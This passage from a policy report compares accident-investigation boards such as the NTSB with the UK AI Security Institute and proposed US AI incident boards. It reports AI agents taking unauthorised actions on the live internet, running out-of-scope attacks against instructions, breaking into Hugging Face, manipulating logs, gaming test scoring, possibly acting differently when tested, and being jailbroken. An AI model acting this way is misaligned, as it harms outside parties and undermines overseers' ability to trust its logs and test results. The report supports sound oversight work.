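The term "enforcement powers" is also ambiguous, because the NTSB cannot enforce its advice but can enforce a subpoena through the courts. The precedent therefore concerns bodies with little power over what companies do after an investigation but considerable power over what they must disclose. Congress never expected the NTSB to rely on voluntary cooperation alone, so the agency provides very little evidence about how a purely voluntary institute, with neither power, would perform.

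### Which features the institutes have

| Feature | NTSB and CSB | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | What it would take to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled evidence | Subpoenas that a court can enforce | No | No | A statute |
| Duty to reply | Binds a few federal officials | No | No | A statute, or a clause in the access agreements |
| Public reports | Yes | Yes, at its own discretion | Some, at its own discretion | A statute, to make publication mandatory |
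| Tracked recommendations | Each has a named recipient and a public status | No | No | A decision by the institute |
| Protected independence | Statutory, though courts have weakened it | No | No | A statute |
| Regulator able to act | FAA, OSHA, EPA and others | None for advanced models as such | None for advanced models as such | A statute |

Voluntary access let the UK institute learn how a model behaves over hundreds of test runs, which it could not have learned from subpoenaed documents. But the developer chooses what to offer. In its November letter to the Prime Minister, which Inc. Russia summarised, the institute warned that companies increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. An institute that depends on voluntary access may not know that such a model exists.

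Former employees might inform an advisory AI institute, but they have reasons not to. Some told the MPs' committee about contracts and financial incentives that discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. An NTSB investigator can require a company to hand over its records and can interview the people who made them.

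A duty to reply would be easy to write, but the American version binds only federal officials. An exact British copy would require a minister to answer the institute but leave the main recipients of its recommendations, developers such as OpenAI, free to ignore it. It would be simpler to write a deadline for replies into the access agreements. A developer could still refuse to reply, but it would have to break its promise openly.

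The institutes most resemble the boards in publishing reports. The UK institute discloses unflattering results about companies it relies on and describes the limits of its tests at length. The boards have an advantage because Congress requires the NTSB to publish its accident reports, while the UK institute can decide what to publish and when. Its letter to the Prime Minister was published at his request, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

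The lack of tracked recommendations is the most obvious gap and the easiest to fill. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the Trends Report as "not intended to make policy recommendations". The institute does suggest changes to developers, but it keeps no public list of what it asked for, whom it asked and what they did, so nobody can calculate an acceptance rate. The claim that the institute works without enforcement powers may be true, but the public cannot check it.

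Independence is weaker still. Burnham moved the institute in a reorganisation he began on his first day in office. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The move probably increased the institute's influence by putting it closer to the Prime Minister, but it also made the institute more dependent on him. A government that wants good news about AI and growth could cut the institute's budget or slow a publication without asking Parliament to change any law.

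In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. Unlike the CSB, the institute has not yet faced a hostile government, so nobody knows whether it could survive one.

A body with no power to compel needs allies in the legislature, and the institute's relations with Parliament are also less settled than the NTSB's with Congress. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade, complained to the institute's director that a meeting request made in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute was handling a serious incident for part of that time, which may explain the delay.

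The institutes clearly have one of the six features, public reports, and could start tracking recommendations immediately. Most of the others require legislation, which weakens the argument as a reason to avoid legislating. A parliament willing to give the institute subpoena power and statutory independence could set up a regulator in the same bill, and the MPs' committee has proposed both statutory access to models and a separate regulator.

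### What developers did after the August report

On 28 July 2026 the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The institute had run one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they did harm. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

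The institute published its account on 4 August, a week later. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, The Business Times reported. Anthropic thanked the institute and said it was running its own investigation, including an analysis of the model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents created fake identities during UK cyber tests*. OpenAI published details of its model's two actions and promised to bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers in the coming weeks to improve how they all run risky tests.

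The companies replied quickly and in fairly good detail, though they had no obligation to reply. By comparison, OSHA missed a 180-day statutory deadline on reactive chemicals. The NTSB would probably grade a promise like OpenAI's "open, acceptable" and wait to see what came of it. The UK institute had published no recommendation to grade the reply against, so there was no formal way to keep the matter open.

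The August report was also unusual because the institute was investigating an accident in its own laboratory. It had allowed the agents onto the internet, in line with its standard procedure, and the developers' filters against cyber attacks were off. To its credit, the institute disclosed the incident promptly. But it was judging its own decisions, and an outside investigator could more easily have asked whether the internet access was a mistake.

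### The September findings on GPT-6 Astra

In late September the institute reported on tests it had run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. This time it used a simulation, so the model could not reach any live system. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after the institute rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer.

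The filters OpenAI uses to block such behaviour were off for these tests as well. The institute said that developers might also need to isolate and monitor the model, and warned that both precautions could become less reliable as models improve. In a recommendation, the NTSB would have named OpenAI, specified what kind of monitoring it should adopt and asked for an answer within 90 days. The published rates are also for the version the institute tested, so outsiders cannot use them to tell what OpenAI changed before release.

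The institute's work this autumn most visibly affected the government. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, while stressing that it was highly uncertain. He read the conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

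Besides the letter, Burnham had in mind a cyber attack that had forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline the week before. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He asked developers to be transparent and offered the institute's help in evaluating their models, but their cooperation remained voluntary.

The institute published its next findings on 1 December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. Alongside the findings, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, advised British organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and to fix vulnerabilities within hours, among other things, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies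 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the centre, conceded that none of the advice was new.

One advisory body had passed its findings to another. Their advice went to every organisation in the country, so no single organisation has to explain why it did nothing.

### The export controls on two Anthropic models

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could bind a developer at short notice without a law written for AI. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safety rules, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow flaw did not justify withdrawing the models.

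The administration then imposed export controls on both. Formally, these restricted access by foreigners, but Anthropic said it could not identify foreign users and employees in real time, so it withdrew the models everywhere. The Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the jailbreak. The department reserved the right to reconsider.

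Lau and colleagues, who give this account, also report that OpenAI had planned no restrictions on its GPT-5.6 models but limited their release at the White House's request near the end of the month. Anthropic had refused a similar request and lost its two models for about two weeks. OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, but Anthropic's experience probably played a part. If so, OpenAI's agreement is poor evidence that voluntary arrangements work without enforcement, because the company had just seen what could follow a refusal.

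The episode reflects poorly on binding power too. A legal technology company sued, saying the controls caused irreparable harm to its developers in Canada. House members from both parties asked the Commerce Secretary for his legal basis. Dean Ball, who had been the main author of the administration's own AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

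White House officials had at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could circumvent the safeguards on any of Anthropic's most advanced models. Security experts thought this might be impossible. The UK institute had already reported in December 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, which supported the experts' view. A public technical finding about Fable 5 would have given both sides evidence to argue from, and might have kept the government from demanding a condition that no company could meet.

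That is a real argument for an advisory institute, but it differs from the argument from precedent. The institute would supply facts to whoever holds binding power, as the NTSB does for the FAA. In June the American government had the power to act but no public finding to justify using it, while Britain has had public findings all year without the power to act on them.

### Testing before anyone is hurt

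The NTSB and the CSB mostly investigate accidents after they happen, while the AI institutes mostly test models before release. The institutes' findings therefore concern what a model might do if someone removed its safeguards or gave it the wrong task. A developer can accept all the test results and still deny that there is a problem.

OpenAI did something similar after the December findings, saying that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The objection is fair, and the institute raised similar ones itself. Its simulated network had no security staff watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. U.S. Steel could not object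 in this way to the findings about the valve at Clairton, because the valve had actually failed.

Evidence from tests is also harder to interpret for an AI model than for a valve, because the model may notice the test and behave differently. The institute said this was the main limitation of its September results, since GPT-6 Astra might have noticed that it was in a simulation.

American regulators have also done little in response to warnings when no one has died. The FAA left the helicopter route near Washington unchanged until the collision, despite its records of close encounters there. If AI developers and legislators treat evidence the same way, they will often make no expensive changes in response to pre-release findings until after a disaster.

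On the other hand, a fix costs much less before release. Replacing cast iron valves means shutting part of a plant, and changing a cockpit means changing thousands of aircraft. A developer that learns of a flaw in a model before anyone uses it can often add a filter or a monitoring system, without having to admit fault to an injured customer. Companies have generally accepted the boards' cheap, specific recommendations more readily than the expensive ones, so AI developers should accept this kind of advice fairly often. They would probably be less willing to postpone a release by six months.

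The gap between testing and investigation may also be narrowing. After its September tests, the institute concluded that information from earlier incidents was valuable for assessing models. But it added that a full assessment requires finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and that researchers do not yet know how to do this.

### Models that change faster than reports

An NTSB investigation can take two years or more. In December 2025 the British government said that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling roughly every eight months. At that pace, it would grow eightfold during a two-year investigation:

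24 months ÷ 8 months = 3 doublings, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

The institute's own tests have gone out of date sooner than it expected. It had planned to use the simulated network from its December report for several months, according to TRT Haber. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to get through the network every time, but the new OpenAI models succeeded the first time the institute tested them.

However, the institute works faster than the NTSB. It published its account of the July incident within a week, and its December findings about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Two weeks is still late for anyone deciding whether to adopt the model, and too late to influence its release. Customers had to wait for publication, although the developer may well have had the results earlier.

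Some advice also remains useful after the model that prompted it is replaced, such as advice on how to isolate a test from the internet or on who may approve an agent's access to outside systems. Similarly, the CSB's request that U.S. Steel assess where its buildings stood would apply regardless of which valve the company installed. The institutes could give more advice of this kind by addressing recommendations to how a company works as well as to the model it is about to sell.

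The slowest step for the boards was usually getting their recommendations adopted, which often took years. AI developers can act much faster when they want to, as Anthropic did with its safeguard in June. Ministers and legislatures have acted no faster on AI than on combustible dust. In November 2026, British MPs were asking for a law whose principle the government had accepted in January 2025.

### A few developers who can say no

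A developer can decline to give the UK institute its next model, whereas an airline cannot keep the NTSB away from a crash site. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so losing one company's cooperation would leave a large gap in the institute's work. Staff who know this might soften a finding without being asked. RAND had a similar worry about the NTSB's party system, but the NTSB could issue a subpoena if a company would not cooperate.

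The evidence from 2026 is more encouraging than one might expect. The institute embarrassed OpenAI in August and September, yet it still received GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November. But the companies had good reasons to cooperate this year. After agents broke out of an OpenAI test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, a refusal would have looked like concealment. Burnham was also phoning their chief executives himself. The institute's access might be less secure in a quieter year, or with a company less worried about its reputation in Britain.

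Naming developers who refuse access, as MPs suggested in 2024, would apply the same pressure more deliberately. It would work best on companies that sell to governments and large businesses. It might have little effect on a developer based abroad that has never promised access.

The small number of developers is also an argument for regulation. OSHA has far too many workplaces to inspect them all, but an AI regulator would have few companies to oversee. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires outside assessments of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A small office could supervise every company that meets those thresholds.

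### Fixes that nobody counts

The best argument for the UK institute may be the work it does out of public view. Narayan told Parliament that its staff assess a model's safeguards and suggest improvements to the company. If the company makes the changes before release, there is no incident, open recommendation or headline. A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the institute's testing was making models safer and that industry was using its findings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

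One published figure fits that claim. The time the institute's testers needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. But the developers had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards, and they employ their own testers, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the improvement they would have made without the institute.

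The NTSB's acceptance rate also leaves out early repairs, but the board's reputation does not depend on them because it has thousands of recorded recommendations. For the UK institute, nearly all repairs may go unrecorded, and the people who vouch for it are its own ministers.

Secrecy is sometimes necessary because a published description of a flaw can help an attacker before the developer has fixed it. A count would not give away much, though. The institute could report each year how many changes it suggested, how many of those developers made before release, how many they refused, and how serious it thought the refusals were. It could name the companies after a delay. Developers might object to being named, and an institute that depends on their goodwill might then leave the names out.

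The FRONTIER Act would also create a similar record. Licensed private verifiers would assess the largest developers and recommend corrective action. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved posed an unacceptable level of catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the weakness, recommended an adequate fix and could show that the developer had not carried it out. PEER once accused the CSB of asking for too little, but these verifiers would be tempted to recommend everything they could think of so that the developer would carry the blame.

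### Who could make the findings binding

An advisory institute needs to advise a body that can act when a company will not. In Britain that would have to be Parliament, and then any regulator Parliament created. The MPs' committee wants a regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, block a release and suspend a service. The institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk to accept, and the regulator would enforce the decision. This resembles the American arrangement for aviation, except that the institute would still mainly test models.

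The government has so far preferred standards to statutes. The institute plans to publish draft voluntary standards covering how developers monitor advanced models and how open they are about automated research. Like the NFPA's codes, these standards would be binding only if a law adopted them.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would give rulemaking to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and allow 180 days for the main regulations. That deadline looks optimistic given how long the FAA and OSHA take. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. But the incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make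 a system misbehave. The power would therefore not have been triggered by the July incident at the UK institute or by anything the institute found out about GPT-6 Astra. Both bills were still before the House in late November and will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for advanced AI, and California's already requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A state could write an institute's findings into such a law, much as California turned the CSB's advice on refineries into rules. But the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding new obligations on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed to let stricter state laws stand, but she had not yet published the revised text.

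The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, is probably the regulator best placed to act today. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate its models, require it to restrict or withdraw them, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The UK institute's reports are public, so the AI Office can use them like anyone else.

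The EU AI Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts alert the AI Office to a model that the panel thinks poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission may then open an assessment, but it does not have to.

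## Boards proposed in 2026 to investigate AI incidents

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would each create a federal board to investigate serious AI incidents. The board in Senator Edward Markey's bill would be fairly similar to the NTSB, with subpoena power and Senate-confirmed members. The other bill, from two House members, would put its board inside an existing cybersecurity agency. Neither bill had become law by the start of December, so developers still mostly investigate their own incidents.

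Such a board would investigate something a model had already done, unlike the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, which mainly test models before release.

In July Senator Warner's office (2026) published the text of a bill for an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board that, despite its name, would have more in common with CAISI than with the NTSB. Its work would be tied to testing models before release. The Commerce Secretary would set it up within 90 days and choose some of its members.

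### Who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know about it for a week, according to a bipartisan letter from ten House members, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. No federal body had a standing responsibility to investigate such incidents and publish its findings.

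OpenAI itself investigated the intrusion. Two American non-profits also examined it: METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. All three published reports on 26 August.

METR, an outside reviewer, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Other developers can use findings like this when they design their own tests.

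But METR and Redwood have no legal powers. To study how the agents reasoned, METR needed records that OpenAI held, and OpenAI could have refused or set conditions. According to the House members' letter, the agents had also manipulated log files. An investigator has to check such logs against someone else's records, and a non-profit cannot force anyone to hand those over either.

METR's report was about the agents, but a safety board would also have investigated the company. At Clairton, the CSB traced the danger to a siting study that managers had refused in 2003. At OpenAI, a board would ask who approved the test, what warnings they had, and why nobody noticed the intrusion for a week. To answer these questions properly, it would need internal messages and interviews with staff, which a company has more reason to withhold than a record of what its software did.

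OpenAI also owed the reviewers no answer to anything they advised, and no agency tracks what it does about their findings.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley, who leads a subcommittee responsible for disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

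Congress can subpoena evidence that METR could not reach. But a senator is a poor substitute for an accident investigator. Within about a month, Hawley had also announced a bill to make developers liable for hacking by their agents. He was entitled to both investigate and propose legislation, but an engineer at OpenAI would have good reason to consult a lawyer before talking to him.

### Senator Markey's board

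Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act after these incidents. Its supporters mainly cite conflicts of interest. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, critics think that developers have too much control over how the public learns about breaches by their own models.

The President would appoint the board's five members, and the Senate would confirm them. According to ExecutiveGov, the board could subpoena evidence and witnesses but could not regulate anyone, and it would have to publish its findings and recommendations. It would also examine failures of government oversight, as the NTSB does.

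The bill copies the NTSB's weaknesses along with its strengths, since a president who disliked the board could leave its seats empty or try to dismiss its members. Congress might also be slow to fund it, as it was with the CSB.

Reports differ on which incidents the board could investigate. ExecutiveGov says it would cover major cybersecurity incidents at federal civilian agencies and elsewhere, particularly in critical infrastructure. SC Media describes a narrower scope of attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face incident would probably fit the first description but might not fit the second.

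Some incidents may not be cybersecurity incidents. Between May and August, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website because the practice form it was supposed to use had failed to load. The department said its systems were never compromised. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that nobody had hacked the model and this was not a conventional intrusion. Transocean delayed the CSB for years by arguing that a drilling rig was not a stationary source, and a developer could similarly argue that a form filled in by mistake is not a cyber incident. Congress would therefore do well to define the board's subject as unauthorised actions by AI systems, whether or not anyone's computer security failed.

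### The ROOT CAUSE Act

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The board would investigate major cyber incidents, identify their causes and recommend ways to prevent more. It would have no power to regulate or enforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

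A majority of the board's members would have to vote for each investigation. They would choose cases under published criteria, and Congress would regularly oversee their work, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The criteria are a useful safeguard because a board that picks its own cases can avoid embarrassing ones. But members could still vote to block an investigation if they owed their positions to officials who did not want it.

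The board's location is the bigger problem. CISA helps protect federal networks and can order civilian agencies to fix weaknesses in them. After a serious attack on the government, the board would therefore often have to judge CISA's own work. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to end a similar arrangement.

CISA is also short of people. MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps* reports House Democrats' claim that nearly 1,000 CISA employees, about a third of the workforce, have been "fired, sidelined, or pushed out" since January 2025. That is the opposition's count, and their bill might bring money for new staff. But a board that had to borrow analysts from CISA would take them away from the agency's daily work.

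A board inside an agency, however, needs no separate headquarters and could begin sooner. Writing it into law would also make it harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no statute. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) proposed one, but the department dismissed the board's members two years later.

| | Markey's board | ROOT CAUSE board | October federal guidance |
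|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena power | Yes | Not reported; the bill has rules on access to information | None |
| Independence | Independent agency; members confirmed by the Senate | Inside CISA | Existing agencies receive reports |
| Publication | Must publish findings and recommendations | Published criteria for choosing cases; no duty to publish findings reported | Asks developers to tell the public, where appropriate |
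| Duty to reply | None reported | None reported | None |
| Protection of those who report | Anonymised channel for near misses | Reviews do not assign liability | Does not address legal privilege |
| Status in early December 2026 | Before the Senate | Before the House | Published 16 October; voluntary |

### The October guidance

The government has meanwhile asked developers to prepare for incidents and report them voluntarily. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. CAISI took part under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the name changed because an executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

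The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The visa applications seem to fit the definition of a control incident, even though they might fall outside a board's authority over cyber incidents.

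The definition leaves out agents that outsiders have tricked. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. This helps engineers separate two faults, but a safety board would want to investigate both, because people can be harmed either way.

The advice on evidence may be the most useful part for a future board. The agencies ask developers to keep time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, along with copies of the model and records of actions that their safeguards blocked. A subpoena could not recover an agent's logs if the developer had deleted them, just as it could not have produced Boeing's missing record of the door plug work. NTSB regulations require aircraft operators to preserve wreckage, but AI developers may ignore the agencies' guidance without penalty.

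The guidance also asks developers to have independent external auditors check their controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That could make reviews like METR's more routine. Developers would still choose the auditors and decide what the auditors could see.

### Late reports and near misses

An investigator cannot start until someone reports the incident. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic did not detect it for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*.

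In an article, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October. He thinks the true number is probably over 80, and says that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. He sells security services, so he has an interest in a high count. He also complains that the guidance is written for developers and not for the organisations their agents harm. That complaint is fair, though one of the practices does ask developers to notify those organisations.

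Chemical plants must report a serious release to the CSB within eight hours, a deadline that is easier to meet than it sounds because explosions are easy to detect. In Philadelphia, the delay was mostly in detection. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have done little to shorten those 72 days, and might even give companies a reason not to look for incidents.

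In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. Congress has not passed a general law requiring such reports. In 2022 it passed a law requiring reports of cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, but CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the rule, and the White House was still reviewing it in November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Once the rule takes effect, the companies it covers will have 72 hours to report.

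Near misses need a different approach because usually nobody outside the company knows about them. Markey's bill would let organisations and individuals report them voluntarily, in anonymised form. An employee might therefore be able to report a near miss that her employer would rather not disclose.

The plan for anonymous reports is probably modelled on NASA's reporting scheme for pilots and air traffic controllers, but anonymity works better in aviation. There are thousands of flights a day, so removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides who filed it. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and a report detailed enough to be useful may identify the developer to anyone in the industry. The board might have to combine several reports or wait some months before publishing.

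The U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), a more modest bill introduced in June, would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems, without creating a board. The reports could show that the same fault keeps appearing, but the programme would not send anyone to investigate the cause.

### Earlier proposals

These bills revive an old idea. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board to review plans for important algorithms and investigate their failures. By then, cybersecurity specialists had been discussing a "cyber NTSB" for years.

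More recent research has concentrated on getting reports to investigators. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends extending reporting schemes to near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports, according to Hoefer. These aims can conflict, because a broad legal duty to report near misses would produce more reports, but companies that feared the consequences might write them as vaguely as possible.

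NIST's workshop in May 2026 distinguished incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated government body, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments for learning (NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). Congress could require formal reports of serious incidents and leave near misses to a protected voluntary channel, roughly as aviation does.

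### Would the reports come too late?

Tatyana Bolton, a former CISA official, objected in 2021 that "the timelines alone would make a 'cyber NTSB' almost impossible" (R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*). She thought the government would gain more by first settling who does what when an attack happens. Her objection is stronger for AI because developers replace their models so quickly.

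The evidence from this summer is fairly encouraging, though. METR and Redwood published their reports 44 days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. The NTSB issued its two urgent recommendations on the helicopter route 41 days after the Potomac collision, and finished the investigation almost a year after that. An AI board could likewise give urgent advice after a few weeks and a full account later.

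Some of the work should also be quicker than in aviation. Investigators do not have to search wreckage for an agent's logs, and they can rerun the task if the developer has kept the model and its test environment. But the model may behave differently the second time, and reading 1,200 agents' records takes skilled people or other AI systems. The October guidance advises developers to have people verify the important facts and to cross-check them with models from a different family. This is sensible because models from the same family may share the faults of the model under investigation.

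The greater risk of delay is in setting up the board. Markey's proposed board would need five nominations and confirmations to fill its seats. It would then have to hire staff who could earn far more at the companies they would investigate.

### Trade secrets

To explain an incident, a board might need to examine a model's weights, training methods and unreleased successors, which are among the most valuable things a developer owns. A leak could help a competitor or a foreign government, and a detailed public report could help someone repeat an attack.

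The NTSB can demand an aircraft maker's design data, but federal law restricts what it may disclose. It may publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, but must normally give the owner notice and a chance to comment first. The ROOT CAUSE Act also has rules on protecting sensitive material.

An AI board would rarely need to take a copy of the weights. Its investigators could run the model on the developer's computers, though they would have to trust the developer to give them the right version. Most of what other companies need to know is also less sensitive than the weights. The CSB explained the Clairton explosion without publishing anything that would help a competitor make coke. Similarly, an AI board could usually explain that a test network had an open connection without describing how the agents used it.

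Secrecy is a stronger objection when the fault lies in how the company trained the model, because the finding may be useless to other developers without details that the company wants to keep secret. A board would need the power to decide whether to publish those details, after hearing from the company, because a developer with a veto could keep the most important cause out of the report.

### Lawsuits and prosecutions

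A candid account of an incident sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that such an account is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

Hawley's bill with Senator Chris Murphy would worsen the conflict. It would make developers civilly and criminally liable for failing to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A near-miss report is good evidence that the developer knew. If the bill passed without protecting such reports, a lawyer might advise the company to write as few as possible.

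The October guidance does not mention legal privilege, so the National Law Review article suggests that companies have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, to preserve it. That is reasonable advice to a client, but it could keep the best account of an incident from everyone else. Information that companies voluntarily report to CISA can be protected from disclosure, but the guidance asks them to send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA.

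The ROOT CAUSE Act may address part of the problem, depending on its exact terms. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. That would only limit what the board could conclude, and a plaintiff might still quote its report in court. ExecutiveGov reported that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings. That would be closer to the NTSB's protection, and possibly broader, since the bar on using NTSB reports applies to damages suits.

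Hawley objects to letting companies describe their products as potentially out of control while avoiding responsibility for the harm. A well-drafted protection would not let them avoid it. Congress could follow the NTSB's rules by keeping the board's report out of the trial and admitting the developer's logs as evidence. Protecting employees from prosecution would be harder, and the NTSB's system does not fully protect them either.

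### Who would act on the advice?

No American regulator has the kind of authority over advanced AI models that the FAA has over aviation, so a board's recommendations, however good, could have no obvious recipient.

This objection is weaker for some kinds of advice, because private recipients have often satisfied the NTSB and the CSB more readily than regulators have. If a board asked OpenAI to change how it isolates a test, the company could do so without any rulemaking. NIST would also be a natural recipient, because it plans to revise its main guide to incident response and examine what evidence organisations should share, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If an incident exposed a weakness in federal networks, CISA could order civilian agencies to fix it.

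Developers would have less reason to follow more demanding recommendations. If a board recommended that a developer stop testing a certain kind of agent until better controls existed, the developer would lose time against its competitors by complying, and a company acting alone might lose more than it gained. The railways had a similar reason not to install train control until Congress required it of all of them.

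Neither bill is reported to require replies to the board's recommendations. Congress could add such a requirement for large developers as well as federal officials, so that after a second incident the board could point to a developer's earlier refusal.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down AI systems. It would also require developers to report incidents, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). If Congress passed both this and the ROOT CAUSE Act, the department that held the shutdown power would also house the investigators. Markey's independent board would fit better with such a regulator, since it could criticise the department for acting too late or not at all.

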